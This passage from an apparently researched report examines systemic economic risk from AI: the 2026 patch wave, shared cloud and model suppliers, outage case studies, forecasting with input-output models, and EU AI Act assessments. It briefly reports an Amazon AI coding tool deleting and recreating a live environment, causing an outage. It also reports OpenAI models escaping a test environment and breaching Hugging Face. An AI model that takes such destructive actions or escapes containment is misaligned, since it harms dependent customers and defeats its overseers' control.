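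October also fits poorly with the idea that patches were breaking many systems. Microsoft's patch release that month was a record and firms were hurrying to repair PHP, yet October was quiet on Downdetector. Large firms may have tested October's fixes for weeks and not installed them until November. In that case, the weeks after the November cluster should also have had many outages, but Giles's figures end too early to check.

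These data don't show Dimon's tenfold increase in mistakes either. If large outages had become ten times as common, Downdetector would record at least ten a week. But most mistakes never become large outages, and the extra staff that banks hired may have caught many of them.

Downdetector doesn't identify the causes of outages. It also relies on public complaints, so it would miss the failure of an internal network like the NSA's or a few hours of lost work at a small company. The figures are therefore good evidence against a large rise in major public outages, but they provide little evidence about smaller failures. The most reasonable reading is that patching probably caused the NSA's outage and may well have caused Chase's, while the other three happened in the same week by chance or for reasons not yet established.

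### Who saw it coming

The outages were only partly a surprise, because several people had predicted a flood of repairs. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could start work before attackers had similar tools, and any flaws the defenders found would need fixing. According to Hendrix and Faler, security specialists had been talking about a "Vulnpocalypse" for months before the model appeared. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". A Google executive warned Congress in June of a deluge of vulnerabilities.

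The warning closest to the eventual problem came in July, when Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, called his newsletter on the subject "Patchmageddon". Chase, part of the same company, had its outage four months later. An organisation evidently cannot tell from a general warning which of its thousands of changes will go wrong.

By September, Microsoft's fixes had disrupted its customers' systems, so anyone responsible for a large network could have known that patches might cause failures. Firms still had to choose between two risks. Installing a patch within a day, for example, might break a firm's own systems, while waiting a month might leave them exposed to attackers. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, compared the choice to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which disrupts traffic but is better than letting the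 bridge collapse. He also admitted that staff did not always have time to test every update fully.

Less attention seems to have gone to the fact that the burden would come from using the model as intended. Anthropic's restrictions addressed misuse by attackers, but the contractors at Bank of America were busy because defenders were using AI well. Their work was worth its cost if the repairs prevented serious attacks, which is hard to measure because attacks that didn't happen can't be counted.

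### Signs of a peak

Linus Torvalds, who created the open-source operating system Linux, saw signs by 9 November that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked, *The Register* reported. Steinhauer also expects a rise and then a decline, as developers repair the underlying problems. In October, the security company Dataminr questioned whether the feared wave of break-ins was arriving.

The number of flaws found each month will probably peak, because a given AI model can find only some of the flaws in a program and every repair leaves fewer to find. Suppose current models could find 10,000 flaws in some widely used software, and testers find a fifth of the remaining ones each month. They would find 2,000 in the first month, 1,600 in the second, 1,280 in the third and 1,024 in the fourth. If a better model then made another 10,000 flaws detectable, testers would find about 2,800 in the fifth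 month, more than in the first. New software also adds flaws. A decline could therefore last only until the next large improvement in AI.

Five days after the report on Torvalds, a newspaper quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, as saying that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Clinton knows more than most people about what Anthropic's next models can do, but the company also sells tools for finding flaws.

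Part of the disagreement may come from each group's position in the supply chain. Maintainers such as Torvalds receive the reports first, companies such as Microsoft then turn them into fixes, and banks such as Dimon's install the fixes last. If reports peaked in early November, the number of fixes could keep rising for some weeks, and the work at banks could keep growing for longer still. Microsoft's October record is consistent with this.

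### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them, so banks, shops and governments depend on it for almost every online transaction. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies say they told the US government first and see no immediate threat to the public. They do not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

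The US government briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses, the *Financial Times* reported.

The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Organisations were already planning to adopt these standards, and the announcement brings that work forward. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up theirs immediately.

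Changing cryptography takes more coordination than installing a patch. A bank can patch its own server alone, but two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same method. The bank has to find every program and device that uses the old algorithms, including those its suppliers built, then replace them and keep the old method running alongside the new one until its last partner is ready. A small supplier that is slow to change can therefore prolong a large customer's work, so the links between firms that spread the shock also slow the response.

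This case shows the effects of a capability apart from its use even more clearly than the patch wave does. The models that found the weaknesses had no customers, so an assessment of direct use would have covered nobody outside the two companies. Yet the news affected prices within hours. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, fell to $41,000 before recovering to more than $47,000, according to CFi.CN. Traders were reacting to the possibility that its cryptography could be broken, which nobody had done.

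Defenders have some advantages that they lacked in April. Replacement cryptography already exists because researchers spent years preparing for quantum computers, and the secrecy about methods may give organisations time to switch in an orderly way. But much of the work will fall to the same technical staff who have been installing patches since the spring. Dimon expects it to add to the pressure on banks and raise their technology spending. A bank that aims for the first half of 2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, will have to test its new cryptography while fixes for AI-found flaws are still arriving.

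## Many sectors relying on the same models and cloud services

Banks, shops and governments all have to replace the same cryptography because they all rely on it, not because they trade with one another. Otherwise unrelated firms can similarly depend on a common supplier, meaning the same model, cloud service or software component. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London and disrupted its cloud services for about six hours. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists banks, courts, hospitals and the Royal Mail among the customers affected. If many sectors come to rely on a few AI models, a fault in one of them could affect a similar range of customers.

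When a shared model or cloud service fails, its customers all fail at once, whereas a cascade travels from firm to firm. After the American disasters, for example, customers lost sales about three quarters later than their suppliers, which gave some of them time to prepare. Customers of a shared supplier also lose the usual remedy of switching to another, just as people whose bank has failed can't go to another bank if it has failed for the same reason. In the tipping models, a small loss of reliability in every link at once does far more damage than separate failures at single firms.

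### Ten firms, one supplier

Suppose ten firms each run their own system, and each system fails independently on 1% of days. On a given day, the chance that no firm fails is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The chance that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1%. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten instead depend on one supplier that also fails on 1% of days, they all fail together on those days.

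| Firms that fail on the same day | Days in 1,000, separate systems | Days in 1,000, one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904 | 990 |
| One | 91 | 0 |
| Two or more, but not all | 4 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 10 |

Each firm loses 10 days in 1,000 whether the firms share one supplier or use several, so a manager who looks only at one firm's record would see no difference. The total number of days lost across all firms is also the same, but with one supplier the typical swing in the number of failures is about three times as large, and there are more days without any failure.

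Whether sharing a supplier does more harm depends on whether failures do more damage when they happen together. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, so two firms failing together do four times as much damage as one. One shared supplier then does about nine times as much damage on average as ten separate systems, and it would have to fail on no more than about 0.11% of days to match them. If the damage just adds up, because nobody would have switched between these ten firms anyway, a shared supplier is the better choice even if it is only slightly more reliable.

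### How concentrated AI's suppliers are

*Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800.

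| Layer, 2025–2026 | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19%, one firm | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 1 |

One firm also sells about 86% of the specialised chips that run AI. The layers closest to ordinary customers are therefore the least concentrated. But the figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models, and Chinese models that anyone can download account for about two-thirds of its activity. Its users probably switch models more readily than a bank or hospital does, so the index may understate how much large organisations depend on a few providers.

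Failures in the most concentrated layers also take the longest to affect customers. If ASML stopped delivering machines, existing chips would keep working, and a shortage would build up over months or years. If a model or cloud service stops, its customers may have to stop within seconds. A failure among the chipmakers' suppliers would therefore resemble the memory shortage, while sudden failures in many sectors at once are more likely to come from models, clouds and other software.

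*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) examines business ties instead of market shares. It uses an AI model to extract investments, partnerships and sales from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The best-connected 10% of companies accounted for 80% of the ties. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic had the most links to companies outside their own cluster, so a failure at one of them could spread to clusters that otherwise have few ties to one another.

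Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this, but the equivalent number of equal-sized companies rose, which suggests that concentration is falling. A large contract and a small trial count equally as ties. The search started from 36 model makers, which may make companies close to them look more central than they are.

An AI supplier can be hidden behind another company. IBM rents models from OpenAI for some of its clients, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. A firm that buys AI services from two companies may therefore depend on a single model without knowing it.

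### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Two large failures before the patch wave, neither caused by AI, show what happens when a common supplier fails. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Windows computers that received it crashed, and crashed again when they restarted. As with NotPetya, the damage entered firms through an update to a program they trusted, but this time the damage was accidental.

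CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers, yet the failure disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. Delta Air Lines alone claims to have lost $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*. The damage was probably large relative to the number of computers because large organisations buy this kind of software for the machines that run their daily work.

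Recovery took much longer than the 78 minutes. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

The case shows the danger of updating a product for every customer at once, which leaves no chance to learn from the first failures. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of these computers first and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. AI companies face the same choice when they update models that run on their own servers. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that such an update can break products that other firms have built on the model. If those firms can't fix the problem by adjusting their own part of the product, they have to change supplier.

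A faulty model may also be harder to notice than a faulty security program that crashes computers, because a model that has become slightly worse at reading medical notes still produces fluent summaries.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other firms. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

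DynamoDB is an AWS database service, and other programs find it through a list of addresses. One program drew up new lists, and three copies of another program put them into effect, so that the system could survive the loss of a copy. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. A second copy was clearing out old lists at that moment and deleted this one, which was now in use. This interaction between the two copies left DynamoDB with no addresses, so programs could not open new connections to it.

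Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers, which depended on DynamoDB, had more work waiting than it could finish before the tasks expired. New servers did not start normally until the afternoon. To customers, many services seemed to break at once, although the failure had spread step by step inside AWS.

The messaging service Signal was among the services that failed for hours during an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the potential loss from the AWS failure at $581 million. A week later, Microsoft's cloud also failed, disrupting an airline, an airport and a telecoms company.

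Customers who kept copies of their data in other AWS regions could still use them. But some services in those regions had a hidden dependence on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, many users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because Redshift checked their identities through Northern Virginia.

AI companies depend on clouds as well. In one incident that OpenAI has described, a cloud provider's maintenance work removed network routes by mistake, and requests between OpenAI's services failed. Two rival AI companies could fail together in this way even if their models had nothing in common. (Haranas lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Microsoft's outage in November 2026, but that outage hit email and office programs, so their models may have kept running.)

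Suppose two AI providers each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000. If half of each provider's failures come from a cloud that both use, both are down on about 50 days in 10,000. A firm that paid for the second provider would avoid only about half of its outages, rather than the 99% it might have expected.

### Outages that AI may have caused

AI agents can now change such systems themselves. The clearest case of customers losing a supplier's service after an AI-made change is an AWS outage in December 2025, though Amazon disputes the cause. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to Reuters, the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

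Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder relays employees' account of a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, and one employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Last Week in AWS notes that Amazon published another rebuttal in March 2026, about incidents at its online shop.

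The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but not that Kiro made the change. A person with the same excessive permissions could also have deleted the system, though most engineers would probably have hesitated. The case shows that an AI-made change can interrupt a common supplier's service, but the outage caused little harm, so it can't be used to estimate how large such failures could be.

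Official explanations attribute the larger outages to ordinary defects. Microsoft insists that AI did not cause its November failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. AI may still contribute indirectly. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that engineers now write software much faster with AI, which may overwhelm the people who review it. David Woods, a systems engineer whom Walker interviewed, says that companies are cutting tests and cross-checks.

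AI has also harmed a common supplier by breaking into it. According to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The quoted reports describe a break-in rather than an outage.

### When many firms make the same mistake

A shared model can also do harm while working normally. If many organisations use the same model, or very similar ones, for the same kind of decision, they may all make the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two forms of it. A bias in one leading language model could affect hiring, lending and online content moderation. Different models could also fail together because their makers used similar data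 or designs. Financial firms using such models might all sell at once in a crisis and make it worse.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten will almost certainly get past at least one. Now suppose all ten adopt the same model, which wrongly rejects only 5%. Each employer makes half as many mistakes, but one qualified applicant in twenty is now rejected by all ten. Every employer has a good reason to adopt the model, and the applicants it wrongly rejects are much worse off.

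A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a bank's fraud detector misses 10% of frauds, and the bank adds another that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 1% of frauds get past both. If half of the frauds that one misses also escape the other, 5% get past both. Shared errors can last much longer than an outage, because nothing stops working and no firm sees the others' decisions.

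The extent of the problem is uncertain. Hacker and colleagues offer a framework and examples but do not measure how often AI models err together. Human decisions are also correlated, since recruiters may share prejudices and lenders often rely on the same credit scores. The harm from AI is the additional overlap in mistakes, which could be large in one field and close to zero in another. Employers can reduce the overlap by giving the same model different instructions or having people review its rejections.

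### The case for sharing a supplier

A large provider may be far more reliable than the systems it replaces, because it can afford specialists, spare equipment and overnight staff, which a small firm usually can't. Even in the October 2025 outage, virtual servers that customers had already started kept running. Reliable service goes unnoticed, as the engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker, and shared failures are easier to see than separate ones. When one firm's own server breaks, only its customers notice, but a cloud failure makes the news.

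Recent figures don't suggest that shared services are failing more often. Walker reports that by mid-November 2026 Downdetector had counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five. This doesn't show that the cloud is more reliable than firms' own systems, because Downdetector has no comparable record of failures in those systems. If damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail, a supplier shared by ten firms has to be about nine times as reliable as their own systems for sharing not to increase the expected damage. That is plausible for a small shop that used to keep its records on one computer, but much less plausible for a large bank.

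Models are also becoming more interchangeable. A dozen providers share the activity on OpenRouter, and firms can run some capable models on their own computers, which protects them from other companies' outages. These alternatives help less when a firm has built its procedures around one model.

Firms can also keep a second supplier. After drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres. Switching works best when few firms need to move. Suppose two AI providers each receive 50 million requests an hour and can handle at most 65 million. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other receives 100 million requests an hour and can't answer 35 million of them.

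The extra load may also bring down the second provider. Microsoft's November outage shows how this can happen within one company. The email system's servers had lost only 14% of their capacity when the Teams traffic arrived, but the hidden defect caused more than 80% of the affected servers to fail, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Firms can guard against overload by paying a second provider to reserve capacity for them, but that capacity would go unused almost every day.

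## How much of the downstream effect can be foreseen

To decide what spare capacity to pay for, a firm has to know beforehand whose failure would stop its work. Analysts can often tell which sectors a shock will reach, but they are much worse at forecasting how large the effects will be and when they will arrive. Production networks are too complicated for anyone to foresee every effect of a shock that starts several steps away, but some of these effects could be predicted if people collected and consulted the right records.

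### What the records cover

Input-output tables exist for most of the world. The latest edition of the OECD's tables (2025), which also link countries to one another, covers more than 80 economies. Another database, listed in the International Input-Output Association's *IO data*, covers 245 economies and 135 sectors. Both end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

Records of sales between individual firms are rare. *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2025) lists six countries with nearly complete records: Belgium, Hungary, Ecuador, Chile, Japan and the Dominican Republic. None of them makes the records public. Commercial databases often list only a firm's main trading partners, which leaves out most of the paths a shock could take. In the paper's reconstructed networks, purchases worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending provided at least 88% of the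 links between firms and their customers' customers.

Researchers have built firm-level supply networks from public data alone. For the United States, they generated 6.5 million firms and 340 million links that match the sector table and firm sizes. In a version for Japan, the number of customers per firm varied about as much as it does in the real records. Simulated failures in these networks showed that a firm's size, number of links and sector are all poor predictors of the damage its failure would do. But because the links are drawn at random, the networks can't be used to determine whether a particular hospital buys from a particular software firm. Data from one country only partly predicts real links in another. *Reconstructing supply networks* (2023) notes that commercial data could not predict the links in Ecuador's tax records.

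Records are also weakest for services, where AI is likely to matter most. Luo, Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Partial Identification of Spatial Production Networks*, asked which American states would suffer most from a shock on the Gulf coast. With public data, they could rank only 0.6% of pairs of states. Surveys track shipments of goods but contain little on purchases of services, and finance, real estate and business services accounted for almost half of the uncertainty. This gap would matter if a regional data centre failed, but not if software became cheaper in every state at once, because a bank would then save the same amount wherever its supplier was.

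No table records which firms depend on which AI models. A sector table would combine a bank's payments to an AI company with its other spending on software or data services. If the bank uses AI through another supplier, as some of IBM's clients do, the payment appears as a purchase from that supplier. If it runs a free model on its own computers, there is no payment to record.

### What averaging firms into sectors hides

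Suppose banks produce $200 of services a year and shops $800, and neither can work without software. Two software firms each sell $40 a year, one only to banks and the other only to shops. A sector table shows a single software sector that sells half its output to banks and half to shops. If either firm closes, software output halves, and an analyst with only the table would expect banks and shops to each lose half their output.

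| | Banks lose | Shops lose | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the sector table | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| The banks' supplier closes | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| The shops' supplier closes | $0 | $800 | $800 |

The estimate is wrong in both cases, for each sector and for the total. But the estimate would be exactly right if something halved the output of both software firms. Sector tables are therefore better suited to estimating the effects of a new AI model that all software firms can buy than the effects of a failure at one of them.

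Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, used records of 243,399 Hungarian firms to measure the error from grouping firms into sectors. They simulated how disruption would spread from the fall in each firm's employment between January and May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Hungary's simulated output loss was 11.5% on the network of firms and 9.6% when the same firms were combined into 86 sectors.

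Diem and colleagues then created 1,000 variations of the shock that differed in which firms they hit, but not in how hard they hit each sector. The sector table gave a loss of 9.6% every time, while losses on the firm network ranged from 10.5% to 15.3%. On average, the table understated the loss by about 19%, and at worst by 37%. Most of this range came from the assumption that firms stop without essential inputs. When firms could replace any input with any other, losses ranged only from 9.5% to 10.8%.

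Errors for individual sectors were much larger. The table understated losses in computer and electronics manufacturing by about 60% and overstated those of firms that support banks and insurers, such as brokers, by 150%. An error of a fifth in the national total may be tolerable, but these sector figures would mislead anyone planning for a particular industry. Both sets of losses come from the same model, so the comparison measures only the error that averaging introduces, not whether the firm-level figures were accurate.

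### Estimates of how easily industries replace inputs

Forecasts of large shocks also need elasticities of substitution, which economists can estimate from industry spending. Suppose the price of paper rises by 10% relative to the average price of a printer's inputs. If the elasticity is 1, the printer buys less paper and spends the same share of its budget on it. If the printer can't replace paper at all, the share rises by about 10%. A 6.5% rise, say from 20% of the budget to 21.3%, implies an elasticity of about 0.35.

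*Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2025) applies this reasoning to 66 American industries from 1997 to 2023. The method compares inputs within the same industry and year, so anything that affects all of an industry's inputs equally, such as a recession, cancels out. The elasticities average 0.35 and range from −0.23 for water transport to 0.87 for insurance. The three negative estimates are close enough to zero that their sign could be due to chance. Hospitals (0.19) find it much harder to replace inputs than computer services firms (0.60) do.

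Using one average elasticity for every industry, rather than a separate one for each, gave nearly the same ordinary yearly swings in GDP, but the choice matters for severe shocks. If productivity in insurance halved and workers could not change jobs, GDP would fall by 16% with separate elasticities and by 26% with the average one.

Estimates for the same industry can also conflict. Gosselin finds that oil refining is among the industries least able to replace inputs, while Poirier and Vermandel find it the most able of 32 industries, and the two margins of error do not overlap. Both studies use data for whole industries over months or years, so neither shows what a firm can do during an outage of a few hours.

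Industries also change how they produce, even when prices stay the same. Gosselin treats any change in spending that prices don't explain as a change in production methods, and finds that these changes tend to be larger in the years after an industry obtains many patents. Such changes made American industries much more dependent on data processing, internet publishing and other information services. Halving productivity in that sector would reduce GDP by 3.9% with the production methods of 2023, but by 1.4% with the methods of 1997 and everything else as in 2023.

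A forecaster in 1997 with the right elasticities and an up-to-date input-output table would therefore have understated the risk 26 years later by a factor of nearly three. If firms build AI into their work faster than they did the internet, a table only a few years old could be just as misleading.

### How sales shares become less informative over time

In Hulten's theorem, even a correct sales share measures only the effect on output in the year of the shock. Ho and colleagues extend the theorem to later years by including the investment that a productivity gain makes possible. They show that a sector's sales share is the sum of the immediate effect on consumption and the present value of all later effects. The share therefore measures the total effect, but not how much of it comes later.

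Construction and the food and accommodation sector each have sales of about 12% of American GDP. In Ho and colleagues' model, 93% of construction's share reflects later effects, because people use buildings for decades. About 90% of food and accommodation's share reflects immediate effects, because people consume meals at once. A productivity gain in construction adds 82% as much to GDP growth in the second year as in the first. A gain in food and accommodation adds almost nothing after the first year.

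Ho and colleagues checked the model against American data from 1947 to 2024 by comparing each sector's productivity growth with GDP growth up to three years later. In the year of a shock, sectors with larger sales shares had larger effects on GDP. This relationship weakened each year afterward. Over three years, goods-producing sectors had a larger combined effect than services, although goods make up less than a third of the economy.

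For AI, this suggests that shocks to computer hardware should last longer than shocks to software. In the model, later effects make up about 69% of the sales share of durable goods, which include computers and chips, and about 45% for the information sector, which includes software publishing. In the data, a shock to the information sector had no detectable effect on GDP growth after a year. The comparison relies on past productivity changes in eleven broad sectors, and AI might affect investment differently if it speeds up research.

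### What forecasters got right and wrong in 2020

The pandemic is a good test of network models because economists published forecasts before anyone knew the results. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reviews the forecast for Britain that the team released on 21 May 2020, two months into the first lockdown.

The model follows 55 industries day by day as firms use up stocks, place orders and stop when they run out of an essential input. Industry analysts judged which inputs are essential by rating whether each industry could keep producing for two months without each of its inputs. A steel mill, for example, needs iron and energy but can operate without restaurants.

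| Source | Fall in British GDP, last quarter of 2019 to second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Median forecast of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% |
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% |
| Bank of England | 30% |
| Official estimate afterwards | 22.1% |

The total was remarkably accurate. To see how much of that was luck, Pichler and colleagues reran the model with 30 combinations of assumptions about the size of the initial shock and how rigidly firms need their inputs. With the same network of purchases, the fall in output ranged from a little over 10% to about 50%. A severe shock with flexible production can produce about the same total as a mild shock with rigid production, so a correct total doesn't prove that either assumption was right.

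The original forecast for individual industries was wrong by about 14 percentage points on average. The preferred later version put car production at 63% of its normal level, when it was a little over 20%, and air transport at about 50%, when it was 3%. Pichler and colleagues suggest that car plants lacked imported parts, which the model left out, and that some plants closed voluntarily to protect their staff.

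The model did better where the effect came through orders. The lockdown hardly restricted public administration or a group of smaller professional and scientific services. Public administration kept working almost normally, but output in the professional group fell by about a quarter because its customers bought less. The model reproduced this difference and the recovery of cement makers once builders returned to work.

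Pichler and colleagues started their forecast from a lockdown that had already happened, so they didn't need to forecast the virus. They could estimate the lockdown's direct effects from which jobs people could do at home and which industries governments considered essential.

Newer models face the same limit. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) simulates about 2,000 workers who form firms, trade and go bankrupt in an economy built from one year's input-output table. Its forecasts for Austria in five years without a crisis were off by 0.42 percentage points on average, about as good as the best professional forecasts. For Germany, it overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points a year. The model could not have forecast the pandemic itself. When Jaraiz added the pandemic's timeline, simulated Austrian output fell by 4.6%, compared with an actual fall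 of 6.6%.

Better computing may help with some of this. In *A differentiable model of supply-chain shocks*, Hamid, Moran and colleagues (2025) fit such models to data more than a thousand times faster than older methods. They criticise earlier work, including that of Pichler and colleagues, for not seriously fitting models to data, but they tested their own method on invented firms. History offers only a few large disruptions to learn from, as they point out, and even fewer caused by AI.

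### What forecasters can now do for AI

Identifying exposed sectors is the most reliable of these forecasts, as long as the shock spreads through purchases. An analyst can use the Leontief inverse to find the direct and indirect customers of the sectors where AI lowers costs most. Standard input-output tables already listed carmakers as buyers of electronic components before the memory shortage, although they didn't show how much of that spending went to memory. Identifying the exposed firms requires records that few researchers can use. If a shared AI model fails, even the list of exposed sectors is partly guesswork, because the amount a hospital or bank spends on AI is a poor measure of how long it could work without AI.

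The size of the downstream effects is harder to foresee, mainly because nobody knows how large the initial shock will be. If software became twice as productive and workers stayed in their jobs, output in the invented economy would rise by 13% with an elasticity of 1 and by 7.6% with Gosselin's average of 0.35, a difference of less than a factor of two. By contrast, Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI will add to American productivity growth and the OECD's highest estimate differ more than tenfold.

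Forecasts of the losses from sudden failures vary widely even when the initial shock is known. The pandemic model's loss estimates differed by more than a factor of four, partly because of assumptions about essential inputs, and the cost of a chip shortage depends heavily on whether buyers have had time to adjust. An analyst can give a range and say which assumption produces each end, but a single figure would be more precise than the evidence supports.

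Predictions of timing are the least reliable. Security specialists warned of a wave of patches months before it came, but they could not say which system would fail or on what day. Forecasters can do better once a shock has begun, because they know from past disasters how quickly losses reach customers, and Ho and colleagues' results indicate which sectors' shocks are likely to last.

AI companies can foresee the start of a shock better than the firms it will affect, because they test models for new capabilities before release. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, knew about the weaknesses in cryptography before the public did. A bank could not have predicted their announcement from any input-output table.

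## What risk assessments examine and how they could cover indirect effects

AI companies document much of what they learn about a model before they release it, and many firms that use AI have to assess it too. These documents could give early warning to firms further along the production network, but most cover only the AI system, its users and the people it makes decisions about. Some mention indirect effects, though few include a method for finding them.

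### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A system is a product, such as a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is a component that many products share, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

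Most duties for a system depend on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Many systems are high-risk because their purpose falls within one of the eight areas that the law firm Cuatrecasas lists, such as employment, essential services and critical infrastructure.

This test can miss systems on which many others depend. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that a program that scores people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud does not. Some people wait longer for a loan if the credit scorer stops, whereas a bank that loses its fraud detector may have to halt payments, causing shops to lose sales.

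The infrastructure category is also narrow. It covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, but not payments. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a system in this category has to directly protect physical integrity, according to Cuatrecasas. An AI that writes software for a power company would probably fall outside the category.

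The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to look for risks that arise "when the high-risk AI system is used in accordance with its intended purpose" (European Commission, *Article 9*) and under foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Recital 65* also includes risks from "the interaction between the AI system and the environment", which could cover risks to the customers of the firm that uses the system. But Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a shop's lost sales would not count.

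The definition of a serious incident covers more indirect effects. It includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, for example, or to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Few outages are irreversible, so an outage that stopped payments for a day would probably not qualify unless it also caused another of the listed harms.

Companies have not yet had to apply most of these rules. EU lawmakers moved the start date for systems in the eight areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports.

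### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to assess systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant effect on the EU market and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Hacker and colleagues read "value chain" as the products and services that firms build on the model. On this reading, the chain includes a bank that buys an assistant built on a model but not a carmaker that pays more for memory chips.

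Hacker and colleagues object that smaller or older models can also do widespread harm, especially when deeply embedded in infrastructure. They contrast the Act with EU financial law, which defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the wider economy. Unlike AI companies, which start from the model, financial supervisors therefore start from the system that might fail.

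The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives model makers a way to comply with the AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, companies that sign the code identify risks, write scenarios for each, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat the process at each major deployment decision.

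Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also consider a wider list of example risks, including those to "critical sectors or infrastructure" and "economic security". They should consider whether a risk can set off "chain reactions" and how many businesses use the model.

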